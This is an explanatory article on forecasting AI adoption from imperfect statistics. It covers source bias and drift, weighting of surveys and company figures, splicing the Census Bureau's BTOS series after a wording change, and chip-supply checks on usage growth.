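A definition that changes over time mostly distorts growth, while an unclear denominator, a missing audit or a figure that is easy to fake mostly makes the level uncertain. The publisher's incentives suggest whether the figure is likely to be too high or too low.

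Adding the grades into a single score would be a mistake, because a poor grade means only that a large error could go undetected. User counts have the worst grades in the table, yet ChatGPT's count roughly matched an independent US poll.

Forecasters usually give too little attention to how risky a figure is to fake. A company risks little by calling itself "AI-first" in a press release, but it risks legal action if it makes a materially false statement in its annual report. Yu and colleagues used annual reports to estimate that the share of S&P 500 firms using AI at least at production level rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025. Companies can still choose how much to write about AI, so the legal risk discourages exaggeration but doesn't rule it out.

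### A measurement model

A simple equation separates the errors that a forecaster has to correct:

log(reported) = log(true) + b + d × t + noise

Here b is the source's bias, d is its drift per year, t is the time in years and noise is the random error in each reading. Natural logarithms turn multiplication into addition. A source that always reads 20% too high has a b of ln(1.2), or 0.18. For small errors, b is close to the percentage error.

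Forecasters can't measure a series' bias from that series alone, because a reported 40% could be correct or could be a true 32% inflated by a quarter. They need past cases in which a better figure appeared later. For each case, they calculate log(reported/better). The average of these values estimates the bias, b, any trend over time estimates the drift in that bias, d, and the scatter estimates the noise.

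Anthropic's run-rates implied revenue 1%, 6% and 1% above the figures in its filings for the first three quarters of 2026. The natural logarithms of the ratios of implied to filed revenue have an average of 0.026 and a standard deviation of 0.028. Correcting for the average overstatement lowers the $81 billion run-rate for the end of October to about $79 billion. Three cases from a single year are too few to estimate how the overstatement changes over time.

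Forecasters can often compare an indicator with a second figure, but not with one known to be more accurate. Google's count of monthly Gemini users for May 2026 was 36% above Sensor Tower's estimate, a log ratio of 0.31. The log ratio equals Google's bias minus Sensor Tower's, so it doesn't show how much of the error is in each figure.

Growth within one unchanged series is safer to use because the bias cancels out. Subtracting the equation for one date from the equation for a later date leaves

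log(reported growth) = log(true growth) + d × (years between) + difference in noise

If a forecaster calculates growth from two different series, the result includes the difference between their biases. The BTOS put adoption at 18% of firms, and the survey of executives put it at 69% at almost the same time. A forecaster who used the first figure for this year and the second for next year would wrongly conclude that adoption had grown almost fourfold.

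A bias that changes over time doesn't cancel out of a growth estimate, even in excellent data. Epoch AI's adoption page also describes ChatGPT records from December 2022 to December 2025 that 5,000 Americans shared with researchers. Recorded use is far more reliable than memory, but everyone in the group had used ChatGPT in 2026, so the records leave out people who tried it in 2023 and then gave it up. If a forecaster scales these records up to the whole population, early use will look too low and growth too fast.

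### Weighting several sources

After correcting each source, a forecaster can combine them in a weighted average, giving each one the weight

weight = 1 / (σ² + τ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and τ is the standard deviation of whatever uncertainty about the bias remains after the correction. Many people consider only σ, which lets huge samples dominate.

Suppose a chatbot company's count implies that 42% of American internet users use its product, while a random poll of 1,000 people finds 35%. The company's count has almost no random error (σ = 0.01), but its definition of a user could easily make it wrong by 30% (τ = 0.3). The poll has more random error (σ = 0.05) but a smaller possible bias (τ = 0.1).

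| | Weight of company count | Weight of poll | Combined estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise only | 96% | 4% | 41.7% |
| Noise and uncertain bias | 12% | 88% | 35.8% |

The estimates average the logarithms to match the model. A larger sample helps only up to a point, because it doesn't reduce the possible bias. Raising the poll from 1,000 people to 100,000 would increase its weight by only a quarter.

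The formula assumes that the sources' errors are independent. If n sources share a bias, averaging them reduces only the errors they don't share:

variance of the average = σ²/n + τ²(shared)

Suppose several polls share a bias with a standard deviation of 0.15, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.10. A single poll has a total error of 0.18. Averaging four polls reduces it to 0.16, and averaging 100 reduces it only to 0.15. A forecaster who treated the four polls as independent would expect an error of 0.09.

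Many sources that look separate republish the same data. The adoption rate in FRED, the worker rate in Allen's note and one of the lines in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's charts all come from the RPS, so together they should count as one survey. As a second source, Gallup's randomly recruited panel probably adds more than another volunteer panel, such as the one Hartley and colleagues used.

### Splicing the BTOS

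The BTOS changed the wording of its question in November 2025. Forecasters can use the series across this break if they splice it, which means rescaling the readings on one side to match the other. The last round with the old wording gave about 10%. The first round with the new wording gave 17.3%, according to Kent Applied, so the splice factor is about 1.7.

Yu and colleagues report that the old series rose 2.3 percentage points in the year to October 2024 and 4.0 points in the following year. Subtracting these gains in turn from 10% gives the earlier readings in this table, where all readings before the break are multiplied by 1.7.

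| October | As published | Growth in the year | Spliced | Growth in the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 3.7% | | 6.3% | |
| 2024 | 6.0% | 62% | 10.2% | 62% |
| 2025 | 10.0% | 67% | 17.0% | 67% |
| 2026 | 24.6% | 146% | 24.6% | 45% |

Growth slowed in the last year, but without the splice it seems to have more than doubled. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% puts adoption in October 2027 at 49% if it is fitted to the last two published readings, and at 34% if it is fitted to the spliced readings. Half of US firms would be using AI by late 2027 in the unspliced forecast, and by early 2029 in the spliced one.

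The factor of 1.7 is right only if the new wording caused the whole jump. Allowing for growth to about 10.8% between the two rounds lowers the factor to 1.6 and raises the forecast for October 2027 to 36%. Ignoring the old series and extending only the readings since November 2025 gives 35%. The choice of method therefore matters much less than remembering to splice the old and new series.

Adjusting figures collected under the old survey wording takes a different factor for different questions. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) gives late-2025 averages of 18% for current use, up from 10% under the old wording, and 21% for planned use, up from 14%, so the factors are 1.8 and 1.5. Multiplying the old planned rate by 1.8 would raise it to 25%, which is above the new rate of 21%, and firms would seem to have cut back their plans just as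 they were expanding them.

The factors differ even more between industries, at 2.6 for manufacturing and 1.5 for professional services. Applying 1.7 to both would create false growth of about 50% in manufacturing and a false decline of about 14% in professional services.

Multiplying by a fixed factor also fails at high rates, since it turns any old reading above 59% into more than 100%. Forecasters can avoid this by rescaling the odds, y/(1 − y), instead of the rate y. A rise from 10% to 17% multiplies the odds by 1.84. Applying that multiplier to professional services gives about 35%, much closer to the actual 33% than the 38% from the fixed factor. Rescaling the odds barely helps in manufacturing, where the new wording really did have a larger effect.

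The October 2026 change to "Super Intelligence" is a second break, but its splice factor is about 0.98, close enough to 1 that a forecaster can leave the total unadjusted for now.

### Projecting generative AI use at work

The RPS data from late 2024 to mid-2026 need no splicing, so they can show how much two readings help predict later ones. According to FRED, 31.0% of workers used generative AI for their job in the last quarter of 2024 and 40.7% did a year later.

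To project a logistic curve, the forecaster chooses a ceiling L and calculates y/(L − y) for each reading y. With L at 80%, the ratio rises from 0.63 to 1.04 in a year, a factor of 1.64. If it grows by the same factor in each of the next two years, it reaches 2.78, which gives y = 80% × 2.78/3.78, or 59%, for November 2027. With a ceiling of 100%, the same steps give 62%.

Forecasters can test these curves on two 2026 readings left out of the fit. The table also includes some alternative curves through the same two starting points.

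| Method | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | November 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic, ceiling 60% | 42.9% | 44.9% | 54% |
| Logistic, ceiling 80% | 43.2% | 45.6% | 59% |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 43.3% | 45.9% | 62% |
| Same number of points a year | 43.1% | 45.6% | 60% |
| Same percentage growth a year | 43.6% | 46.6% | 70% |
| No change | 40.7% | 40.7% | 41% |
| Actual | 43.4% | 45.2% | |

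Both logistic curves and a straight line come within a percentage point of each actual reading. The logistic curve with a ceiling of 60%, which almost nobody would have chosen in advance, comes closest in the second quarter. Constant percentage growth misses by 1.4 points, which is less than the survey's margin of error. The test therefore rules out only the forecast of no change, and the remaining methods' forecasts for November 2027 still differ by 16 points.

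With 3,500 workers in each round, random error in the starting readings adds a margin of about six points either way to the 62% forecast, even if the ceiling is right. The choice of starting date also matters, because the rate was higher in August 2024, at 33.3%, than three months later. A forecaster who had used August 2024 and August 2025 would have predicted 41% for the second quarter of 2026, four points too low, and only 47% for November 2027.

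Using every reading reduces the influence of any one of them. A logistic curve fitted to all eight quarters gives 56% for November 2027 if the ceiling is 80%, and 58% if it is 100%. A sensible central forecast is therefore in the high 50s, with a range from about 50% to the mid-60s.

These are forecasts of what the RPS will report. To forecast the true share of workers, a forecaster must also correct for the survey's bias and widen the range to allow for uncertainty about that bias.

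### What the supply of chips allows

AI companies can't serve more use than their chips can handle, so forecasters can use the supply of chips as a check that doesn't depend on anyone's user count. Total use can grow only if companies run more chips, get more output from each chip, leave fewer idle, move chips from training to serving customers, or switch customers to smaller models.

Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that capacity to run models on the long tasks AI agents do grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that chips can improve much more at running models than their raw speed suggests.

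Memory is one reason. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's total memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read that data, is growing 4.1-fold a year. It estimates that overall capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year if model size and request length stay fixed.

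The same article says the number of tokens processed grows roughly tenfold a year. Dividing ten by 3.4 or 4.6 leaves a factor of two to three that new and better chips can't explain. Smaller models, fuller use of existing chips and a shift away from training could together account for it. So a tenfold rise in tokens is believable, but a tenfold rise in the same work on models of the same size would be doubtful unless many chips had been idle.

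The world's AI chips may have had plenty of spare capacity. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 5 billion tokens a second worldwide, counting both input and output. If requests have eight input tokens for every output token, that is about 0.6 billion output tokens a second. Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could have produced up to 20 billion a second with the open model Kimi K2.6. But long requests reduce that figure to 0.5 billion, and the leading companies' models are probably larger. Anthropic has also cut customers' quotas at busy times, which suggests that its chips were near their limit.

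The limit applies to the world total, so one company can grow faster by renting chips from others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of 16 million in operation. They could in principle have quadrupled their computing power without anyone making another chip.

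The supply estimates also have errors. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of two, and its counts include chips that companies have received but may not have installed. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and the figure of 16 million in operation is based on a one-quarter delay between sale and operation. A constant delay hardly affects growth, but if the delay grew from one quarter to two over a year in which the total sold rose 2.6-fold, the number in operation would only about double.

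This check is most useful against steep extrapolations. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in the autumn. Another year of growth at that rate would take this to $9.8 million a day, or almost $10 billion a day for 1,000 researchers, so the doubling can't last a year, though it may have been real.

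Computing costs also limit how fast revenue can grow. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing costs have grown fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about 58% of its $17 billion in revenue. Revenue had grown 12-fold in a year. If computing costs could never fall below 30% of revenue, revenue could outgrow them by only another factor of two. After that, revenue could grow no faster than computing costs.

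### Should forecasters discount every interested source?

A simple alternative is to cut every figure from a self-interested publisher by a fixed percentage, such as 20%. Companies choose which figures to announce, and outsiders can check only some of them. A fixed rule also guards against forecasters' tendency to trust figures that support what they already believe. For a new company with no track record, a fixed cut may be the best method available.

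But the rule would have made some good figures much worse. The third-quarter revenue implied by Anthropic's run-rates was off by 1%, and a 20% cut would have raised that error to almost 20%. The cut would also have lowered the share of Americans online implied by OpenAI's user count from 33–42% to 26–34%, below the 35% in the poll.

Interested parties do not always exaggerate. AI laboratories sometimes have reasons to understate their progress, and analyst firms have erred on both the high and low sides. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argued that the phrase "goods and services" in the bureau's question was too vague and left out AI use in departments such as finance and sales. Ramp had an interest in criticising the official measure because it publishes a competing index, but the bureau gave much the same reasons when it changed the question.

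A flat percentage discount doesn't change a forecast of the growth rate, because it lowers every reading by the same proportion. If companies expect forecasters to take 20% off their figures, they also have a reason to inflate them first.

Costa uses a more flexible method for market shares, giving the range of estimates and the likely direction of each publisher's bias instead of picking one number. A forecaster who needs a single number can treat the discount as a first guess and let the source's record change it:

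b = (m/τ₀² + n × x/s²) / (1/τ₀² + n/s²)

Here m is the first guess at the bias, τ₀ is the uncertainty of that guess, n is the number of past checks, x is their average error and s is the uncertainty of each check. Suppose a forecaster first assumes that a company overstates its figures by 0.2, give or take 0.2, which means a discount of 18%. Three checks then show an average error of 0.03, with an uncertainty of 0.1 in each check. The estimated bias falls to 0.04, and the discount to about 4%.

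A source's track record should count only for the kind of figure that somebody has checked. Anthropic's past run-rate figures have been accurate, which is a reason to trust its next one, but not its estimate of how much research Claude leads.

### How targets get gamed

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. A count of users normally tracks real use because a company mostly raises it by attracting users. If managers' bonuses depend on the count, they will look for easier ways to raise it, such as moving a chatbot's button to where people tap it by accident.

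Token counts are especially easy to inflate. Epoch AI's article on the compute crunch says Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 700 million each. That figure doesn't suggest cheating, but if a company ranked its staff by tokens used, anyone could climb the ranking by leaving an agent running overnight on a pointless task.

In the measurement model, gaming appears as drift that begins when the measure becomes a target. From then on, the source's earlier record is no longer a good guide. Forecasters should ask when the publisher, its staff or its customers first had something to gain from the number. They can also compare it with a measure that is harder to manipulate, for example by checking whether paying customers grow along with users.

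### Writing questions that survive a changed definition

A forecasting question can fail even if nobody manipulates the statistic. Suppose that in September 2025 somebody had asked whether the BTOS would show at least 15% of firms using AI by the end of the year. At the growth rate then, the share would have reached about 11%, so a careful forecaster might have given a 3% probability. The new wording then lifted the share above 17%, and the question would have resolved as "yes". The forecaster's Brier score would have been 0.94, almost the worst possible, despite a correct view of AI adoption.

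Surveys can also change what they call the technology. If a forecasting question specified only "the share of firms using artificial intelligence", people could disagree about whether a survey that asks about "Super Intelligence" still measured that share.

A good resolution source needs a public method, a regular release date and a publisher that gains nothing from the result. FRED's version of the RPS adoption rate meets these conditions fairly well. A question might ask what value FRED will show on 1 June 2028 for series RPSGENAIUSAGESHAREWORK in the fourth quarter of 2027. It should then settle in advance:

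- **Wording.** The question quotes the survey's current wording and says that a new name for the same technology doesn't count as a change.
- **Revisions.** The value on the stated date counts, even if the researchers later revise it.
- **A break in the series.** If the publisher asks both versions of the question in one round, the ratio between the answers gives the splice factor. If not, the factor is the first new reading divided by the last old one, after allowing for growth in between.
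- **Limits to splicing.** If the factor is above 1.25 or below 0.8, the question is void, because the answer would depend too much on the adjustment.
- **A missing release.** The question names a second source and says how to convert its figures, or it is void. "A similar study" is too vague, since similar studies can differ several-fold.

Choosing the limits before anybody knows which side they favour matters more than their exact values. Voiding a question wastes the forecasters' work, but a disputed splice can reward whoever argues best. In yes-or-no questions, it also helps to set the threshold well away from values that a small change in wording could produce.

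If a question has no such rules, forecasters have to account for the chance of a new definition. The Census Bureau changed the BTOS question twice in its first three years or so. If changes come at random and at the same rate, the chance of at least one in the next year is nearly half. Two changes are very little evidence, but they are enough to make a narrow forecast range for the published figure hard to defend.
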